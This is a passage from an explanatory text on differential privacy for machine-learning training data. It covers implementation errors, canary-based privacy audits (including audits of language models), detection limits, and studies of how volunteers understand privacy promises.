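That total is an upper limit, and releasing only the best trial's model probably leaks less. One method chooses both the number of trials and their settings at random, so the privacy loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. It doesn't work with automatic tuning programs that choose each trial's settings from earlier results. Researchers have shown that the choice of settings can expose unusual people's data, but only in small models whose trials had no privacy protection. Uncounted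 tuning on private runs is therefore a smaller danger than a missing clipping step, though it still makes the stated ε false. Ponomareva and colleagues advise tuning on similar public data where possible, or otherwise reporting one ε for the final run and another that includes the tuning.

Programming errors can do more harm. One is to keep batch normalisation, a layer in many image models that rescales each record using the average of its whole batch. Ana's recording then affects everyone else's gradients, so clipping her own gradient no longer limits her influence. Another error is to skip the noise for parameters whose gradient is zero. In a language model, the parameters that changed would reveal which rare words appeared in the batch.

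*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) tested the published code of a new training method whose stated ε was 0.21, and showed with near certainty that the true value was at least 2.79. An ε of 0.21 means that joining can multiply a volunteer's chance of a bad outcome by at most 1.23, while an ε of 2.79 allows a factor of about 16. NIST's 2023 draft compares writing such code to writing cryptography and, as with cryptography, recommends using existing libraries.

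### Auditing with planted volunteers

The test that exposed this error is called an audit. It turns the limit on membership inference around. If an attack succeeds more often than a given ε allows, the true ε must be larger. The basic version runs as follows:

1. The auditor invents a canary, a test contribution designed to be easy to detect. For a person-level guarantee, this has to be a whole invented volunteer with as many recordings as a real one could give.
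2. The auditor trains many models with the canary in the data and many without it.
3. The auditor attacks each model and counts the true and false positives.
4. The auditor converts the two rates into a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

If a test has a true positive rate of 20 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0, ignoring δ and sampling error. A curator who promised an ε of 2 has therefore broken the promise, while one who promised 8 may have kept it.

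Sampling error can change this verdict. If the rates came from 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that ε is at least about 2.3. With the same rates from 100 models of each kind, the auditor can be equally confident only that ε is at least about 0.8, which is too low to show that the promised limit of 2 was broken.

Training 2,000 models is easy for the phone model and out of the question for a large language model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) found a way round this in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. The auditor makes many canaries, tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes in, trains once, and then guesses the result of each toss. The auditor may skip the doubtful ones. With δ = 0, the chance that any one guess is right is at most:

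e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This is the same limit that kept an attacker starting at even odds to 73 per cent at ε = 1. If the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 95 right, ε is at least about 2.2 with 95 per cent confidence. The method takes little computation, but it is imprecise. Even 100 right answers out of 100 would show only that ε is at least about 3.5, so an audit of this size could never show that a claim of ε = 4 was false.

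The canaries also dilute the real volunteers' data. A hundred invented volunteers among 5,000 real ones would hardly affect the model, but among 34 they would outnumber the people it is meant to learn from. A curator with a small pool would do better to train many separate test models and release none of them.

Recent work has mostly improved the canaries. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Panda and colleagues designed new ones for fine-tuned models. On one model trained without differential privacy, their attack found 49.6 per cent of the new canaries at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for an earlier design. This raises the lower bound on ε from about 1.4 to 3.9, although the model leaks no more than before. On a model trained with a guaranteed ε of 4, their audit gave a lower bound of about 1.

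### Reading an audit that finds nothing

The gap between 1 and 4 could mean that the model leaks less than the guarantee allows, or that a better attack would reveal more leakage. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, audits come close to the calculated ε when the auditor sees every training step, but stay far below it when the auditor has only the finished model's predictions. An audit can therefore prove that a curator broke the promise, but not that the curator kept it.

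Some audits barely distinguish strong protection from weak. In *LLM-CEG*, Mivule (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on invented medical records and found that an attack did about equally well at ε values of 0.5, 2 and 8, so such an attack doesn't help in choosing among them.

Brännvall and colleagues want auditors to state a detection limit, as laboratories do for blood tests. Their example is an attack that wrongly flags one record in 1,000, applied to 1,000 training records. On average, one record will be flagged by chance, so the auditor needs at least four flags before suspecting a leak. To be 95 per cent sure of getting four, about seven records must be leaking, even if the attack catches every one. If it catches only a tenth of them, about 68 must be leaking. An auditor can therefore report "no leakage detected" when several people are exposed, and Ana, with her limp, is likely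 to be among them.

A tester can also easily weaken an attack without meaning to. On one set of images, the same attack found 12.9 per cent of training records with 64 shadow models and as little as 2.7 per cent with eight. A curator could deliberately create the same problem by trying several attacks and publishing the most flattering result, so the auditor should choose the method in advance.

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines that treat a trained model as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every individual. The guidelines call for testing but don't explain how to design a test or how much its result proves. Brännvall and colleagues know of no organization with a mandate to vet such tests.

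Volunteers can't run an audit themselves, because it requires access to the training program. Running a published program in secure hardware, as Google does, would give them better evidence, so that outside experts can read the code that will run. Those experts may still miss an error, so an audit remains useful.

### What volunteers make of the promise

People seem to care about the risks that differential privacy reduces. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) surveyed 2,424 people for *"I need a better description"* and found them more willing to share information when the leaks they worried about were less likely. But the descriptions companies and agencies used gave people haphazard expectations, some of which were wrong for the system described.

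*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments about a health app. Participants understood differential privacy better when the text described its implications instead of its definition or how it works. Those who read about the implications were also more willing to share data under the local model than under the central one, which suggests that they understood the difference in trust.

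Neither result shows that people can judge a particular ε. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 963 people. Explanations that gave odds worked better than sample outputs, and better than a standard description that left ε out. People told about ε were more willing to share than those given the standard description, and their willingness fell as the protection weakened. The choices were hypothetical, so real volunteers at a consent screen may respond less carefully.

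For the 5,000-person pool, the curator could tell volunteers: "Suppose someone uses our models to guess who took part, and their method wrongly picks out 1 in 100 people who didn't take part. If you take part, it has at most a 3 in 100 chance of picking you out."
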